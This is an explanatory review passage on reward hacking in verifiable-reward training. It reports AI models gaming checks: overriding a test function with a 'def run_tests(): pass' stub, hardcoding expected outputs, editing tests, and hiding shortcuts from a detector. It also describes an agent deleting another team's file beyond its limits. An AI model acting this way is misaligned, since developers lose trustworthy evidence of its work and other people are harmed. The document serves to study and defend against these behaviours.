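In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, simple Python functions and tool calls (a model's requests for actions such as sending an email). Each verifier had a strict version and a version with common bugs added deliberately. One buggy version takes the first number in a response as the answer, so if the right answer is 12, it accepts "It is not 12. Final answer: 15." Other generated responses repeated a field with different values, or printed the expected output without computing it.

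| Verifier | Wrong responses that the buggy version accepted | Most effective repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Require a clearly marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the values in the call, not just the field names |
| Python functions | 56% | Ignore printed text and add hidden tests |

The strict versions accepted none of the wrong responses, but this is weak evidence about verifiers in general because Ray designed them to catch these same kinds of error. Testing existing open-source verifiers on some of the cases is more informative. *Math-verify* accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text without the required marker, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task demands. A stricter verifier based on the algebra library SymPy also accepted all 40 correct responses, but none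 of the 60 wrong ones.

A third tool, *jsonschema*, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A false-positive rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works unless it also accepts correct work.

Ray then used the verifiers as rewards for a simple learning program that chose among response templates. With the buggy arithmetic verifier, the program's average reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of its responses were correct. With the strict verifier, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its responses were correct. In another experiment, a search looked for wrong tool calls that the verifier would accept, and in 98 of 100 trials it found one within two attempts. Random guessing could do about as well, because a verifier that accepts 87% of wrong responses has a 1 − 0.13² = 98% chance of accepting at least one of two. The experiments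 did not train a language model, so they do not show how soon one would find the same bugs.

### A model instructed to cheat

The most resource-intensive attack is to tell a capable model to find wrong solutions that pass. AlphaVerus did this for formal specifications with its exploit model. Kiele and colleagues did it for unit tests by giving a model a correct function and its tests, then asking for a subtly wrong version that would still pass. An attempt succeeded if the result passed those tests but failed a much larger set.

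| Source of the wrong programs | Success on HumanEval | Success on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Automatic rules, such as changing + to − | 4.4% | 5.7% |

With feedback on its failures and up to two more tries, Gemini wrote incorrect programs that passed the supplied tests for 98% of the HumanEval problems.

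Rajan attacked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in an audit first published in June 2026. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and, in most runs, the beginning of the reference fix, which it was told not to reproduce. Rajan then ran each passing patch next to the reference fix on further inputs and called a task *hackable* if the two behaved differently. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs:

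| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is stricter, since a patch that differs only on inputs outside the bug report may be an acceptable alternative.

The audit had to compare passing patches with the reference fix to avoid counting correct patches as hacks. Its first version gave a rate of 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the attacker had written the reference fix. Without seeing the fix, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced it in 31% of its passing patches. If a fix is short, the easiest passing patch may be the correct one, though the model may also have memorised some of these fixes.

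In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without showing them the verifiers. They found 323 tasks (16%) that a model could pass by cheating. But they had the same difficulty, because a judging model classed a quarter of the passing attempts as honest solutions.

These rates show how often a check can be exploited, and models may exploit it much less often. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker found hacks for 9 of 112 tasks. Model reviewers confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard (0.9%) were wrong. They applied strict rules, so this figure is a minimum.

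### Repairs that reject correct work

A verifier change that blocks a successful attack must still let honest solutions pass. Zhong and colleagues automated these repairs with three models. An attacker tries to pass the verifier dishonestly, a fixer changes the verifier to block the attack, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver passes, and then the attacker tries again.

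They ran this loop with Gemini 3 Flash as attacker and fixer, letting the attacker read the verifier, and tested the repaired verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its success rate with known exploits fell from 62% to zero on KernelBench, where the tasks require fast code for graphics processors, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a repair made for one task protects them all, which probably explains much of the difference. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later loop that also keeps honest solutions mistaken for exploits from reaching the fixer. According to Rajan, it reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

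Checking a repair with a solver that attempts the task afresh is a better safeguard than checking it against a single stored solution. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by checking repairs only against the reference solution, and one repair blocked a legitimate way to load compiled code. The check missed this because the reference solution did not use that method and still passed.

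Model-written repairs need to be run, since they often fail and a judge may not notice. In Rajan's audit, 65 of 105 new tests (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. Before Rajan added a step to discard such tests, a judging model declared 7 of 8 hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

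### What a failed attack leaves open

Claude Sonnet 5.5 found more than twice as many hackable tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 in the same test suites. An attack can therefore fail because the attacker is too weak, even when the verifier is exploitable.

Rajan tested the graders for scientific tasks, which require outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. An agent had up to an hour per task to find a shortcut, and it found none in the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also took correct outputs for 40 tasks and damaged them in simple ways, such as adding noise or replacing values with blanks. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them was meant to check the location of an optimum but checked only the number of rows and the minimum value. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding the weakness.

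An attacker can also share the test writer's misunderstanding. For example, a model that thinks the median is always the upper middle value will consider a function that returns that value correct, so it will not submit the function as an attack.

Shared weaknesses seem to matter less for faults in the verifier's software. The repairs that Zhong and colleagues developed with Gemini 3 Flash also worked against Claude Opus 4.7, whose success rate on KernelBench fell from 61% to zero.

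### Admission checks in Self-Play SWE-RL

A self-training loop constantly produces new tasks and tests, so it has to check them automatically. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) describes a loop in which one model plants bugs in real software and then learns to fix them. The loop starts with a project's code and the packages it needs, without bug reports or instructions for running tests.

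The model, acting as the proposer, submits a package of five files: a patch that introduces a bug, a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would catch it, a list of the test files, a script that runs the tests, and a parser that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures. The package must pass seven checks before the solver sees it.

1. *Test files.* Every listed test file must exist in the original project, and the list must include every file that the weakening patch changes. The loop can then restore the original tests before it grades a solution.
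2. *Parser.* The parser must reliably convert the output into a result for each test.
3. *Test script.* On the original code, the script must report more than a minimum number of passing tests. This confirms that the tests accept a working program.
4. *Bug scope.* The bug patch must change a minimum number of files.
5. *Bug validity.* A minimum number of tests that passed on the original code must fail on the buggy code. In effect, the bug is a mutant that the tests have to reject, so a solver that changes nothing will fail.
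6. *Test weakening.* Some of the failing tests must pass once the weakening patch is in place. This shows that the patch hides part of the bug, as in real projects, where bugs survive because the tests miss them.
7. *Inverse mutation testing.* The loop restores one changed file at a time, leaving the others broken. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass.

The last check catches patches padded with unnecessary changes. Suppose a patch breaks two files and makes a harmless change to a third to reach the minimum number of changed files. Restoring the third file fixes no failing tests, so the loop rejects the package. The check can also reject a good bug when every failing test needs two broken files restored, because restoring either one alone fixes none of the tests.

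The solver then receives the buggy code with the weakened tests. Its instructions are the reverse of the patch that weakened the tests, which shows the tests it has to satisfy. The loop deletes the project's version history, where the solver could find the original code. It also restores the listed test files before grading.

The proposer's reward is −1 if its package fails a check and −0.8 if the solver fixes the bug in all attempts or none. Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate. With two successes in eight attempts, the reward is 0.55.

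Wei and colleagues trained Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, and its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. Rewarding the proposer for passing the checks, regardless of the solve rate, worked almost as well. Every experiment used all seven checks, so the results do not show which ones mattered.

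Valid packages could still be poor exercises. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. Asking the proposer to delete substantial code or undo past changes worked better.

The checks also test only one wrong program, the one with the planted bug, and do not search for others that would pass. The solver sees all the tests that define the bug, so it could write code that handles only those cases. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they recommend keeping some tests hidden.

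Wei and colleagues also describe how a very capable proposer could defeat the checks. It could plant code that fails at random, at the rate that earns it the most reward, and make the program too obscure for the solver to find the cause, leaving the solver nothing to learn. Requiring repeatable results would not stop this, because the outcome could depend on the exact text of the solver's code, making it the same on every run but still unpredictable. The researchers doubt that more rules could prevent such strategies. They suggest basing the tasks on a wide range of real projects and not training the proposer so far that it stops following its original instructions.

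## Checking whether passing solutions are genuine

Attacking a verifier shows which wrong solutions it could accept. Developers also need to know how many of the thousands of solutions accepted during training solve the task. People can read a sample of them. Automatic checks can cover them all, but they must test something that the original verifier did not.

### Hidden tests

The *visible tests* determine the reward. Developers can also run the accepted programs on *hidden tests*, which the model never sees and which do not affect its reward. If both sets of tests are correct, the share of programs that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one is the share that training rewarded by mistake.

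This gap can become enormous. In an experiment with the open model Qwen3-4B, a function named `run_tests()` checked each solution to a programming problem. The prompt mentioned the function's name, but did not say that a solution could replace it by defining another function with the same name. A replacement this short would pass every problem:

```python
def run_tests():
    pass
```

Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to do this after 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By step 200, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only its own version of the function, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. So at least 93% of the answers passed the visible check, but at most 21% were correct. A model trained without the flaw almost never cheated.

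The gap also includes honest mistakes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve programming-contest problems under a prompt that allowed it to recognise the visible inputs and print the expected outputs. About 41,000 of its programs passed the visible tests. A judging model, GPT-5.4, classed 40% of these as honest and correct, 20% as honest but wrong, and 40% as shortcuts, so about a third of the programs that should not have passed had ordinary bugs. Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts. In this study, 150 programs with shortcuts passed them, nearly always because the program also contained an algorithm that solved the hidden cases.

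A trick that works on every problem can spread during training, as the `run_tests()` trick did, unlike the scattered bugs in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests. Developers can use mutation testing to check how well the hidden tests catch bugs.

### Renaming the objects in a task

Hidden tests need new inputs with known answers. For some tasks, a program can create these by renaming the objects in the original task, since the correct answers carry over. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call this *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*. Two tasks are isomorphic if they have the same logical structure and differ only in the names of their objects.

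Their tasks ask a model to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Here is a small example:

| Train | Its car | Colour of the car | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | east |
| train1 | car1 | blue | west |
| train2 | car2 | red | east |

The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model could instead answer "train0 goes east, train2 goes east". The plain verifier checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction, so it accepts both.

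The test then works as follows.

1. The model writes one answer to the original task.
2. The verifier checks this answer on the original task.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name, for example changing train0 to t5 and car0 to c8. It leaves the colours and directions alone.
4. The verifier checks the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed task.
5. If the answer passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one, it is a shortcut.

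| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 and train2 go east | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has car0 or car2 | Passes | Fails |

The last answer is a list written to look like a rule, and GPT-5 wrote an answer of this kind. Both lists fail on the renamed task because the names they mention no longer exist, so they identify no train as eastbound.

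A general rule mentions no names, so renaming cannot make it fail. But the test can miss a shortcut that doesn't use names. If every eastbound train had a unique combination of colour, length and load, a model could list those combinations instead, and the list would still work after the renaming. Detecting this shortcut would require testing the model's answer on new trains.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 tasks, divided equally among four levels of difficulty, to models that were mostly released in 2025 or earlier. The table shows the ones that had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or that the researchers presumed had:

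| Model | Tasks solved with a valid rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 80% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 39% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 12% | 0 |

Eight other models, which presumably had no such training, took no shortcuts. The researchers conclude that this training causes the behaviour. The comparison supports this less clearly than it first appears to, because three of the eight rows in the table also show no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about three quarters of the total. OLMo gives a cleaner comparison, since version 3.1 had more of the same kind of reinforcement learning as version 3. Shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 between the two versions, a small change in 1,000 tasks.

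More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks, which suggests that models list the cases when they cannot find the rule, much as in the X-Coder audit.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the plain verifier and the other with the renamed version. They scored both copies out of 10 with each verifier. In the run rewarded by the plain verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The plain score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run rewarded by the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each verifier, but the explanation is simple, since an answer that lists names gets no reward on the renamed task.

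### How early the answer earns a reward

Hidden tests and renaming can detect answers that stop working under new conditions, but not correct answers that the model copied, for instance from a solution accidentally left in the prompt. The model may then write plausible reasoning that ends in the copied answer, which can mislead readers.

Copying should take less work than solving the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a method called TRACE. The method cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how much reward the early answers earn. For mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each point and averages their rewards.

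If r(x) is the average reward when the model has only the first fraction x of its reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

score = ∫₀¹ r(x) dx.

For example, suppose the cuts come after each fifth of the reasoning, so that the average of the five rewards approximates the area:

| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
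| Model that copies the answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Both models earn the full reward in the end, but the second could have earned it almost immediately. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average before training. This assumes that the model did not cheat before training.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In others, the verifier accepted any negative number. One model calculated that there were 115,200 ways to arrange some books, then answered −115,200. Its early answers were already negative, although reading its working would not have revealed the trick.

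The researchers compared TRACE with much larger models that read the complete reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cheating that the method finds, and which is 1 for a perfect detector. For a three-billion-parameter model that could find answers in its prompts, the results were roughly these:

| Task | TRACE | Larger model reading the reasoning |
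|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a leaked answer, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once the cheating had begun. Reasoning length did not distinguish cheating from honest work. TRACE can also help developers find an unknown loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and the model correctly identified the ID numbers as the loophole.

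TRACE has several blind spots:

- *No reasoning.* In one programming experiment, the smallest model learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut.
- *Answers that are easy to guess.* On a multiple-choice question, an early guess can earn a reward without any loophole.
- *Overthinking.* A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer gets a high score for honest work. Training can make this habit more common.
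- *A starting model that already cheats.* This raises the threshold, so the method misses more cheating later.
- *Shortcuts that take work.* If the leaked answer is a sum that the model has to calculate, the early answers may earn little. A reader is more likely to notice this kind of cheating, though, because the model tends to write the calculation out.

In self-training, a model may also reach its answers sooner because it has improved or started writing itself easier tasks. Scores stayed flat in the researchers' training runs without gaming, but those runs used a fixed set of problems.

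### A detector that reads the model's internal state

Jiang and colleagues developed HackTrace, a detector that uses a language model's internal states to estimate whether the model is taking a shortcut. These states are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for every token, or piece of text, as it writes. Simple classifiers score the states, and the most accurate version also uses information about the final code and tests. HackTrace adds about 8 milliseconds per solution and does not need to run the language model again.

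The researchers trained and tested it on 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns to write and revise its code, and in some attempts it could also edit the visible tests. Prompts encouraged shortcuts to produce enough examples to learn from. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts. A human auditor, assisted by a language model, agreed with the final labels in 97% of 305 cases.

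The labels mark all attempted shortcuts, including ones that failed. When the model could edit the tests, only 294 of 11,003 shortcuts in the training data fooled the grader, so a detector trained only on successful cheating learns to treat the other 10,709 as honest work. The researchers calculated the chance that a detector gives a shortcut a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, which is 0.5 for guessing. On problems with editable tests, this chance was between 0.13 and 0.65 for detectors trained only on successful cheating, and at least 0.94 for those trained on all attempted shortcuts.

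The full detector scored 0.997. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest attempts, it caught 99% of shortcuts. These are results for new problems under the same kinds of prompt. The researchers also removed the sentences that encouraged cheating and applied the detectors without retraining them. The table shows the version that reads only internal states, at the threshold that had flagged 1% of honest work in the main test:

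| Access to the tests | Attempts with a shortcut | Shortcuts caught | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0.9% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Editable | 19.5% | 82% | 3.0% |

With read-only tests, the estimate of the share of shortcuts caught is imprecise because only 37 of 4,000 attempts contained one. At these rates, the detector would flag about 31 attempts, of which 27 would contain real shortcuts. With editable tests, removing encouragement to win "by any means necessary" did not reduce cheating, although the prompt still gave passing as the model's only goal. Denying the model permission to edit the tests would be a more dependable safeguard than watching for edits.

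HackTrace is less reliable on kinds of cheating that were not in its training data. When the researchers left out examples of test tampering, its scores for detecting test tampering fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. In a different programming environment, one version of HackTrace scored 0.917 and another only 0.634, although the second had done slightly better in the main tests. Developers therefore need to measure a detector's error rates on their own tasks before relying on it.

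### Using a detector as a penalty

Developers may want to punish cheating during training as well as detect it. Jiang and colleagues gave the model the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B under the prompt that allowed shortcuts, with read-only tests. The table shows results on new problems, including measured success, which follows approximately from the published shares:

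| | No penalty | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the visible tests | 56% | 31% |
| Share of those passes that cheat | 85.1% | 1.5% |
| Attempts that pass honestly | 8.3% | 30.8% |
| Attempts that pass honestly and also pass the hidden tests | 5.1% | 18.8% |

Measured success fell by almost half while true success more than tripled. A developer who watched only the visible tests would have preferred the worse model. Even with the penalty, about 40% of the passing programs failed the hidden tests, mostly because of ordinary bugs, which the detector was not meant to catch.

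A small penalty can have almost no effect. With λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes and gets the maximum detector score still earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0, so training still favours the shortcut. In runs that also included some problems with wrong tests, 81.3% of passes were cheating with λ = 0.5, compared with 81.6% without a penalty. The share was 29.8% with λ = 1 and 2.7% with λ = 10.

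The calculation must also include shortcuts that the detector misses. In the `run_tests()` experiment, a correct solution earned 3.5 points and an honest failure in the right format earned 0.5. The researchers simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time and took 3 points from any solution it flagged. A shortcut then earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than an honest failure, and in one run cheating became common. A 4-point penalty would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest solutions flagged by mistake.

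A detector used in the reward can also stop working, because training favours any shortcut the detector misses. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they replaced HackTrace with a detector based on word frequencies. At first, the new detector ranked a shortcut above honest work 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, and cheating accounted for 46% of the passing solutions in training. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector scored 339 of 344 below 0.5. HackTrace, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of them.

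Those figures show why a check loses its value as evidence once a model has trained against it. Suppose 100 solutions pass, 46 of them are shortcuts, and neither detector flags any honest work. HackTrace would clear 56 solutions, about 2 of them shortcuts, so a cleared solution is probably honest. The word-frequency detector would clear 99, about 45 of them shortcuts. The share of shortcuts would fall only from 46% to 45%, so this detector's approval is almost no evidence that a solution is honest.

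HackTrace kept working as a penalty in runs of up to 360 steps, but a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still find a way around it. The researchers could tell that it was working only because they had other ways to identify cheating, including GPT-5.4's judgements and the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would teach a model to evade detection by delaying its rewarded answer until the end of its reasoning, though they did not test this. At least one check therefore has to stay out of the reward, as in a held-out audit.

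### Repairing tasks that allow false passes

Developers who find a shortcut can repair the task instead of penalising the model, but they must first find the flaw that made the shortcut possible. Luo and colleagues found such flaws in an audit of 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent did not do the intended work, and the share of passes that are unearned the *integrity gap*. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the record shows how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating mattered to the grade. For example, one agent wrote seven working tests but put them in the wrong file. The pass was unearned because the verifier did not check a requirement, but the agent had not cheated.

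Repeating a recorded exploit is not enough to test a repair, because the protected information may be reachable another way. On one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command that had retrieved protected information from the project's version history. The old exploit then failed, but a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere on the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers removed that copy, further attempts by two models produced one legitimate pass and never reached the protected information.

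New attempts also show whether an honest agent can still solve the task. In another case, agents had to reconstruct a robot's description from its parts, and three models had downloaded the published description from different places. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off network access. One of nine new attempts succeeded, and it was honest. These cases come from a set of only three repairs, but they show that an exploit can fail while another route to the same information stays open.

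Shortcuts are hard to locate when an agent has run for a long time. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of research agents, most of them with cheating inserted by the researchers. A typical record has more than a million characters and only one command that involves cheating. Claude Opus 5 was the best model at identifying those commands, with an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100, according to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the search by planting shortcuts whose use a program can recognise. This method reliably counts how often a model takes the planted shortcuts, but it cannot reveal other flaws.

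### How often current models cheat

The rate of cheating varies widely between models, and newer models do not always cheat more. Luo and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of them had passed, and measured the share of tasks in which at least one passing attempt involved a violation. Among Claude models, the share rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among GPT models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

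Some of that fall comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, because the comparison leaves out failures and a model that stops cheating may fail a task. This explains little of the change for Anthropic's models, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. A larger uncertainty is that access to version history and the internet varied between runs, so some models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

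A more recent comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are the rates for some leading models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
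| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's press coverage of the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

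These rates come from finished models carrying out agent tasks rather than models in self-training loops. The rates measure how often the models cheated across all runs, so they can't be read as the share of accepted work that is wrong.
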